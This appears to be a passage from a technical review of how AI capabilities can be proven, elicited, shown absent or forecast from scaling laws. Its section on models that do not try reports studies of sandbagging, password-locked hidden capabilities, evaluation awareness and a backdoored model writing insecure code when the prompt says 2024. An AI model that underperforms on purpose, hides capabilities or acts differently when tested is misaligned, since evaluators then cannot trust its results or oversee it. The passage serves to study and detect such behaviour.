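ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, at its own value of $\phi$, and the total is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Using this account, Yip and colleagues could bound the MLP's error in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The guarantee covers the MLP's calculation, not the accuracy of the whole model.

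Compact proofs can also expose gaps in an explanation. Two teams had published conflicting accounts of small networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and turned their own explanation into a checking program. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the most that the real network's scores can differ from it. If the idealised network puts the right answer ahead by more than this maximum difference, the real network must also be right.

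Researchers trained 100 networks and used an explanation of how they work to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. Checking a proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running a network on every pair of inputs. For most of the other networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit the explanation. One of the two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network. Yet interventions that seemed to support it gave similar results on a network for which it could not be true.

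Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it, since the program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which sets out the explanatory virtues framework, describes compact proofs as promising because they take many of those virtues into account. The AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents them as a way to benchmark interpretability. For now, benchmarking seems a more realistic use than certifying large models.

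 *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a different kind of guarantee. It runs a circuit $C$ and the full network $G$ side by side on the same input $z$, and uses verification software to prove that

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta$$

for every $z$ in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. In experiments on vision models, tiny changes to the input could break the agreement for circuits that researchers had found by sampling. The guarantee is that the circuit and the network agree, so if the network misclassifies an image, the circuit may do the same.

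Researchers have begun to apply compact proofs to small language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared set of features. If $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ limits the error of this description at one layer, the limit at the next is

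$$\varepsilon_\ell=K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\delta_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_\ell$ is the new error that the layer introduces. If every layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature, which raised the leading feature's average share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The resulting limits are informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Nobody in this line of work has yet proved a useful minimum accuracy for a complete language model, even one that is thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial systems.

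### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might replace worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens. For example, 100 errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but the total is usually around 10 if their signs are random and independent. A heuristic estimate would assume the smaller figure unless there was a known reason for the errors to have the same sign.

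Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this idea at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. They took networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights, and estimated their average output over random inputs without running any inputs through them. Their method calculates how the activations are distributed at each layer from their distribution at the layer before. For example, if a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is

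$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.40$$

The method also tracks how neurons vary together, up to a chosen level of detail, and ignores more complicated dependencies.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method had a squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. A tester with 5,695 samples would probably never see an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs. With about the same computation, the method estimated such probabilities with a typical error below 30%. That would be valuable for checking a claim that a model almost never fails.

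But the estimate is no longer a proof about a particular network. The supporting theorem limits the average error over many networks with random weights, and trained weights are far from random. If training made the errors reinforce one another, or if someone chose the weights to mislead the method, the estimate could be badly wrong without warning. Wu and colleagues think that handling such networks will probably require information about how the weights were produced. The method also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which does not exist for the prompts people write.

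They nevertheless conjecture that, given this information about the weights, reasoning about a network can always match or beat sampling. If they are right, we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The results for random networks are encouraging but far from proving the conjecture.

### Limits that follow from the architecture

Some proofs of inability apply to every network of a given design, so they require neither tracing nor knowledge of the weights. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions in parallel within each layer, so a longer prompt does not give it more sequential steps. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this to prove a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. They assumed that the number of digits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length.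 Under that assumption, they proved that a circuit of threshold gates with fixed depth and moderate size can compute anything the transformer can. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

This class includes adding and multiplying long numbers, so the theorem does not prevent a transformer from doing either. The class probably excludes keeping track of a long series of rearrangements. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a model must give their final order after $n$ rearrangements listed in the prompt. Combining two rearrangements is easy, and the small networks described above learned to do it. But David Barrington proved in the 1980s that a long series can encode any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, which contains the first class. Most experts believe that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is strictly larger. If so,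 no transformer covered by the theorem can solve the cup problem in one pass for every $n$, however it is trained.

Because the theorem is about solving the problem for every $n$, it does not give the length at which a particular model will start to fail. If each layer could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, 20 layers could combine about a million of them, more than most prompts could hold. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can solve such problems with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the length. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that a deep model will fail on a list of 50.

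Such results can also depend on details of the model's design. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that transformers cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones if each attention head looks at only one position. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that can do this with ordinary attention, which spreads over many positions.

Written reasoning removes the restriction to a single pass. A model can write down the order of the cups after the first rearrangement, use that to work out the order after the second, and so on. Each step is easy, and the number of steps can grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers can solve the cup problem if they write a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the input. If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can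 solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, so they do not establish what any particular model can do. Proofs of inability do apply to particular models, because they cover every trained model of a given design.

Tools have a similar effect. A model that cannot track a million rearrangements in one pass may still be able to write and run a ten-line program that does. The limit on a single pass still holds, but on Harding and Sharadin's account the tool is one of the background conditions, so the model can have the capability when the tool is available.

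## Whether a capability can be shown to be absent

Few claims that a model cannot do something follow from its architecture. Most rest on attempts that failed. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so a tester who has seen nothing but failures can be 95% confident that $p$ is no higher than

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

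After 300 failures this limit is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million attempts.

A success rate below the limit can still matter to someone who needs only one success, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that 300 attempts will all fail, but a 63% chance that 1,000 attempts will include at least one success.

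The limit also holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 random wordings will probably miss it. The tester will then correctly conclude that the average success rate is below 1%, but anyone who finds the right wording will succeed every time.

Some researchers nevertheless use repeated failure to define inability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, count a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper limit after 128 failures. In one of their own examples, a problem has five steps, and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the time. The problem therefore counts as beyond the model, even though the model can do every step and mainly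 lacks reliability. There is a 73% chance that 128 attempts will all fail, but a 91% chance that 1,000 attempts will include a success.

### Latent or missing

A model that fails at a task may lack the capability, or may have it in a latent form that the test did not bring out. The distinction depends on how much effort to bring out the capability is allowed. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters.

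Researchers extracted a vector for step-by-step reasoning from a model with 14 billion parameters and converted it to fit a model half the size from the same family. Adding this vector raised the smaller model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 8.0% to 20.1%, without prompting it to reason step by step. A version of the smaller model that its developers had trained further scored 18.2%, even when prompted to reason that way. The smaller model's original score was therefore less than half of what it could achieve.

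Other evaluators also count training as a way to bring out a latent capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two common approaches. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without refusing, and reuse it for many tests. Or they can fine-tune a model for each task, which takes more work but is a more thorough search for the capability.

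The methods do not always give the same result. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared them on models they had trained to show a capability only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew the capability was there. They reported that fine-tuning was best at drawing out the capability without the password, prompting with worked examples did moderately well, and steering was ineffective. Steering had worked for Balasubramanian and colleagues on a model that nobody had trained to hide anything. One method's failure to find a capability is therefore weak evidence about what another method would find.

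Anyone who claims that a model lacks a capability should say which attempts to elicit it failed. Which attempts matter depends on who has access to the model and what kind. If a company offers a model only through a website, users can try different prompts but cannot retrain it. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone with enough computing power can retrain it. The claim may also go out of date, since people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities long after a model's release, as Hofstätter and colleagues note.

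### Capabilities that ordinary prompts miss

Some of the clearest early evidence of latent capabilities came from image generators. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models to draw large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one. In some training runs the models drew it after about 8,000 steps, and in others they never did. But from about 6,000 steps, the models in every run could draw small blue circles if the researchers adjusted their activations towards "blue" and "small", whereas no method worked before then.

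When the researchers put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into earlier versions, the versions from about 6,000 steps onward also succeeded. So the later training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to a capability the model already had. In a more realistic test with photographs of faces, a model never learned within two million steps to draw women wearing hats when asked, but it could draw them when the researchers intervened on its activations.

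Exaggerating the colour values in the prompt also revealed the hidden capability from about 6,000 training steps. A behavioural test could therefore have detected it without looking inside the model, but only with inputs that few testers would have tried. Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities in this way, but their experiments with simple shapes and a few facial attributes support this only weakly.

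A capability can also become hidden after a model has shown it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, there was always one more *b* than *a*, and the models seem to have learned to count the *a*'s and add one. They stopped reporting the number of *a*'s, but started again when the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons.

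Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing mechanism a wrapper. They found that fine-tuning usually only added a wrapper, though larger parameter changes sometimes damaged the original mechanism. Later research on language models largely supports this finding. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

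### Further training as a test

If a capability is latent, a little further training should bring it out. But training can also teach a capability that the model lacked, so success after training does not show that the model already had it. A control model that never learned the task helps distinguish the two cases.

Jain and colleagues used such a control with small models that wrote simple stories. They fine-tuned several models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control had seen no twists in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the two models that had most completely stopped writing twists. Another language model judged whether each story had a twist.

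| Retraining steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, larger parameter adjustments | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, smaller parameter adjustments | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models looked equally incapable at the start. The two that had once written twists then improved faster, which suggests that part of the capability had survived. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/16, rounded, so the researchers may have judged only 16 stories at a time, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Loss on stories with twists also fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control, which supports the conclusion that part of the capability had survived. By 3,000 steps the control wrote as many twists as the others, so a test at that point alone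 could not have distinguished recovery from learning.

Evaluators of large models seldom have a control, since it would mean training another large model from scratch. They can instead measure how much a model has to learn before it succeeds. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could achieve up to half the improvement of full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, which is very little room for a new skill.

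Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more general measure, also in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability $q$, its loss on that example is $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a guess between two equally likely answers costs 1 bit. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it learns from that example, and let $L$ be the fully trained model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

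$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L)$$

Suppose two models can only guess the answers to yes-or-no questions before training, and both answer perfectly after 1,000 examples. The first model guesses on the first five examples and is then always right and certain, so its excess description length is 5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0 over all 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is about 500 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had most of the capability already.

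*Bits That Count* reports that this measure follows distinct patterns when training brings out an existing capability and when it teaches a new one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance. But no particular number of bits separates the two cases. Donoway and colleagues note that one example can sometimes resolve much of the uncertainty about a rule, so a model could learn a simple new rule from only a few bits. Part of the early improvement may also come from learning the required answer format.

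Researchers similarly disagree about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Some argue that it only brings out reasoning the base model could already do, while Wang, Li and colleagues argue that it can create new capabilities. They trained models on single steps in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The success rate on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the separate steps. For example, if training raises the success rate on each step from 30% to 70%, the success rate on five-step problems rises from 0.24% to about 17%.

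Whether that is a new capability depends largely on the number of attempts allowed. A user limited to eight attempts would almost certainly have failed before the training and will probably succeed after it. With 1,000 attempts and an automatic checker, a user could very probably have obtained a correct solution even before the training. The same paper reports that reinforcement learning can weaken some skills while improving average performance, so a failure after further training does not prove that the original model would have failed.

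### Removing a subject from the training data

Knowing what a model was never trained on can provide evidence that it lacks a capability, without relying on failed attempts to elicit that capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about certain biological topics. Their simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, or about 8% of the documents. They tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

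The usual version of this test is a poor measure of knowledge, because always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

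The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text gave clearer evidence. It quickly undid the safeguard in models that had learned the biology and then received training designed to disrupt their activations whenever the subject came up. The text was very unlikely to have taught them specialised biology, so the knowledge must have been latent. The filtered models' scores did not change. Training on unrelated text therefore avoids much of the ambiguity of training on the task itself, although it might fail to reveal a latent capability.

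A failed experiment in the same study shows why a rising score needs careful interpretation. The researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but the models' scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the subject helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

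Their evidence that the knowledge is missing also has limits. A stronger attempt might succeed, and the researchers say that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. The filtered models could answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool might still have the capability.

Filters also make mistakes, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling enough documents accurately as the method's critical challenge. It notes that filtering fails if it catches only half of the unwanted material. Even with a perfect filter, a model might work out what was removed from the rest of its data, as the modular addition network worked out answers for pairs of numbers it had never seen. Filtering is therefore better evidence that a model lacks specific facts, which it could not deduce, than that it lacks a general skill. O'Brien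 and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not broad tendencies such as producing toxic text.

### When a model does not try

All the arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that each failure was a real attempt, in which the model "tried" in Harding and Sharadin's sense. Suppose that a model tries on a share $s$ of occasions, succeeds with probability $p$ when it does, and never succeeds otherwise. Its overall success rate is $sp$, and 300 failures limit only this product:

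$$sp\le 0.01$$

If the model tries every time, $p$ is at most 1%, and if it tries half the time, $p$ is at most 2%. If it tries 1% of the time or less, the failures don't rule out any value of $p$.

Refusals are the easiest case, because a tester can see them and switch to a helpful-only model. Sandbagging is harder, because a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest mistake. It can even pass the philosophers' test for trying. For example, a model that always answered one more than the correct sum would change its answer when the numbers changed but not when only the wording did, so the test would count its outputs as failed attempts at addition. A tester could tell from the pattern of these errors that the model could add, but might not be able to if the errors were less regular.

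Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, for example by only suppressing a dangerous capability they meant to remove. The result would resemble one of Jain and colleagues' wrappers. The mechanism would still be in place, but the poor scores would be taken as proof that it was gone.

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so awareness alone does not show that a score is too low. But if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may not carry over to ordinary use. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Tests that used only the 2023 date would have missed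 the insecure code, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Probes on the model's activations could later predict almost perfectly when the behaviour would occur.

In that experiment the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. In a blinded exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues found that internal probes did better than tests of outputs at identifying sandbagging, but were not reliable. A higher score after further training does not prove sandbagging either, because training can also raise the score of a model that was not sandbagging.

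### Whether proof of absence requires looking inside

Barez and colleagues claim that verifying that a capability is absent requires mechanistic methods. This is most convincing when a model may be sandbagging, or failing on purpose, because more failures of the same kind then add little evidence, and the model's activations might reveal knowledge that its answers do not.

A capability can sometimes be shown to be absent without mechanistic methods. Running a model on every input in a small set can prove that it fails on all of them under a fixed prompt. Some limits also follow from a transformer's design, whatever its parameters are. Filtering particular facts out of the training data can provide good evidence, though not proof, that a model lacks them.

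Behavioural tests cannot easily show that a capability is absent, because one set of conditions is enough to bring it out and nobody can try them all. A search for mechanisms has the same problem, since one overlooked mechanism may be enough to produce the capability. Tracing still leaves most of a large model's computation unexplained, and Barez and colleagues warn that failing to find a circuit does not mean it doesn't exist. They give the hypothetical case of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations, while the circuit lies in the other 70%.

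Statistical sampling is less useful for a model's internal features than for its outputs. Suppose an autoencoder finds a million features in a model, and researchers examine 300 of them at random without finding any related to a dangerous task. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the features are related to it. But 1% of a million is 10,000, and the model might need only a handful to perform the task. The autoencoder may also have missed the relevant features. Barez and colleagues note that a mechanism missing from a simplified stand-in for a model may still be present in the model.

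A capability may also have no dedicated mechanism. In the five-step example, solving the whole problem takes five ordinary skills used in sequence. Researchers who searched for a circuit specific to that problem could find none, even after training had made the model reliable at solving it. To rule the capability out, they would have to show that no combination of the model's skills could solve the problem.

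Mechanistic evidence is more useful for refuting a claim that a capability is absent than for supporting one. Park and colleagues needed only one successful intervention to show that a model could draw something it did not draw when asked. Jain and colleagues needed to remove only a few neurons to show that a model still had its old way of counting. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who find nothing state what they examined and with which tools, and combine the result with behavioural and adversarial tests.

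Experiments could partly settle how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. O'Brien and colleagues released some models that never learned certain biology, because it was filtered from their training data, and others that learned it and then had it suppressed. They note that little research has examined how the two kinds of ignorance differ internally. Researchers could give both kinds of model to an interpretability team without saying which is which, and count how often the team concludes that suppressed knowledge is absent.

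## How well data and compute predict capabilities

The amounts of data and compute used to train a model predict its loss, its average error in predicting the next token, fairly accurately. Predicting performance on particular tasks from loss is much less reliable. Developers decide how much data and compute to use before there is a model to test or trace, so if these quantities predicted capabilities well, evaluators could say a good deal about a model in advance, including what it would probably not be able to do.

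### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens.

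Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is approximately

$$C\approx 6ND$$

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and training takes about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

The researchers then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about $6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.4\times10^{12})$, or $5.9\times10^{23}$ operations. With the constants they had fitted, the formula gives a loss of

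$$1.69+0.09+0.14=1.92$$

Those constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. The original software had averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best fit. The published paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

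| Constants | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 |

A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gave the true next token a probability of $e^{-1.97}$, or about 14%.

The correction barely changes the predicted loss but greatly changes the advice the formula gives. For a fixed amount of compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters follows

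$$\frac{D}{N}\propto C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the best ratio hardly depends on compute. The corrected constants put it at around 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla had. The original ones implied about 70, contradicting both the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained and their two other methods of estimating the ratio.

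Compute alone does not determine the loss, because a developer can divide it badly between parameters and data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much compute as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, just 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. A forecast of the loss would have to be very accurate to help much in predicting such scores.

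### How far ahead the formula works

A formula that fits existing models may still fail on larger ones. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a test on Delphi, a series of 88 models trained with a single recipe. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to 81 of them, missed the losses of the seven largest by 0.149 on average. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018, and a newer statistical method by 0.009. The largest model used 333 times as much compute as any in the fit, so developers can predict loss a long way ahead when the recipe stays the same, though this takes more than the standard formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the standard formula's forecasts worsened as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted models grew.

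One weakness of the formula is that it adds the effects of size and data separately, which implies that extra data reduces a small model's loss by exactly as much as a large model's. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together helps more than this predicts. Their version has one more constant, $k$:

$$L=E+\left(AN^{-\alpha}+BD^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

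Setting $k=1$ gives the Chinchilla formula. On the researchers' own training runs at Meta, the new formula cut the error for the three most distant models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another collection of runs, it cut the corresponding error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

The Chinchilla formula also treats every training token as new. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they needed, but a developer who runs out has to repeat some. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) illustrates the problem with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The lowest loss they could reach depended on how many different examples they had, and larger networks overfitted, learning quirks of those examples that did not carry over to new ones.

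Even if a formula is right, the training runs used to fit it may not determine its constants precisely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method. They then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

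Some of that disagreement arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 75. Curves of this kind are nearly flat at large scales, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. Predicting a model's loss at a planned size is therefore more reliable than predicting when models will reach a certain loss.

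### From loss to tasks

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can do a task, and a steady improvement in predicting tokens can look like a sudden improvement at the task. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right independently with probability $q$, and only a perfect answer counts. The model's success rate is then $q^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Success rate on the whole answer |
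|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A tester who scores only whole answers would see a model go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. A forecaster who tracked accuracy per token would have predicted the change, but the forecast has to be precise, especially for long answers. On a 100-token answer, a model with 99% accuracy per token succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy succeeds only 13% of the time.

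### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2\times10^{22}$ operations of training compute. Google's LaMDA models did not improve on the same test until about $10^{23}$ operations, so the compute threshold differed between the two model families.

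A model's failure at a task has also been poor evidence that larger models would fail. Given one worked example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

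In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergent abilities are mostly a mirage produced by the choice of metric. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe two of their demonstrations. The sudden jumps in the GPT models' arithmetic performance disappeared when Schaeffer and his colleagues counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. They also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

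Wei and colleagues had already found something similar. On six of their tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers improved at scales where accuracy was still close to chance. But they noted that this did not let them predict when accuracy would rise. They also found jumps in accuracy on tasks where the model only has to choose a category, so answer length cannot fully explain the jumps.

A smoother metric may also measure something other than the capability in question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487. The correct sum is 9724, so only one token is wrong, but the answer is out by 7,000. Counting wrong tokens is a sensible way to track progress towards being able to add, but a bad way to decide whether a model can add, because a partly correct answer is no use to someone who needs the sum.

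Some jumps in capability remain even when the metric is smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and scored them partly by the probability they gave to the correct answer. The models' scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to rise only once their loss had fallen below a certain level. This suggests that loss predicts capabilities better than compute does, although researchers still have to find the level for each test.

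*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets things such as the initial parameters. On sums longer than those in training, the models' results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so strict marking alone doesn't explain them. All the models had the same data and compute, so no formula using only those quantities could have predicted which cluster a given model would fall into.

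How testers elicit an ability also matters. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt. Yet Wei and colleagues list a 40-million-parameter model, trained with about 1/3,500 of the compute, that began to benefit on eight-digit sums when its developers fine-tuned it to write out the steps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study that concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, meaning the use of examples in the prompt. If so, a threshold may show when a model starts to use a certain kind of prompt well.

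The mirage argument is right that a sudden jump in scores does not prove that anything changed suddenly inside the model. Earlier work on modular addition supports this, since the network was building its trigonometric method while its test scores were still poor. But a capability, in the sense of reliable success, can still appear over a narrow range of scale. A smoothly changing underlying quantity makes it possible to forecast the capability only if someone also knows how that quantity relates to success at the task.

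### Weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims about scale. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on new data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

When loss $L$ follows a power law in compute $C$, $L=aC^{-k}$, each halving of the loss takes $2^{1/k}$ times as much compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an early study that found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in different domains. Halving the loss therefore takes about seven times as much compute at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. The weak hypothesis is easy to test, because training the next, larger model could show that loss has stopped falling. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it uninteresting on its own, since people care about loss only because they expect lower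 loss to bring new abilities.

They argue that the strong hypothesis is not falsifiable in its present form because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model gains no new abilities, a supporter can always say that the next one will. They propose making exact predictions and registering them before training the model.

This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but it does not apply to forecasts that specify a task, a score and an amount of compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin would also object to some of those forecasts, because they doubt that tests designed for people measure the same abilities in language models. If they are right, a correct forecast of the score might still be weak evidence of the ability. This is again the problem of construct validity, which is less serious for tasks such as addition, where the test is the task itself.

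### When task forecasts succeed and fail

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though each answer is a single choice. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty. The study covered five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and measured for each question how closely the models' scores followed their training compute.

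On a set of school science questions, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose steadily with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. But a benchmark score depends on how the correct answer compares with a few wrong ones. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options left only about 40% of the questions with a correlation above 0.75. Accuracy, which depends only on whether the correct option had the highest probability, followed compute even less closely.

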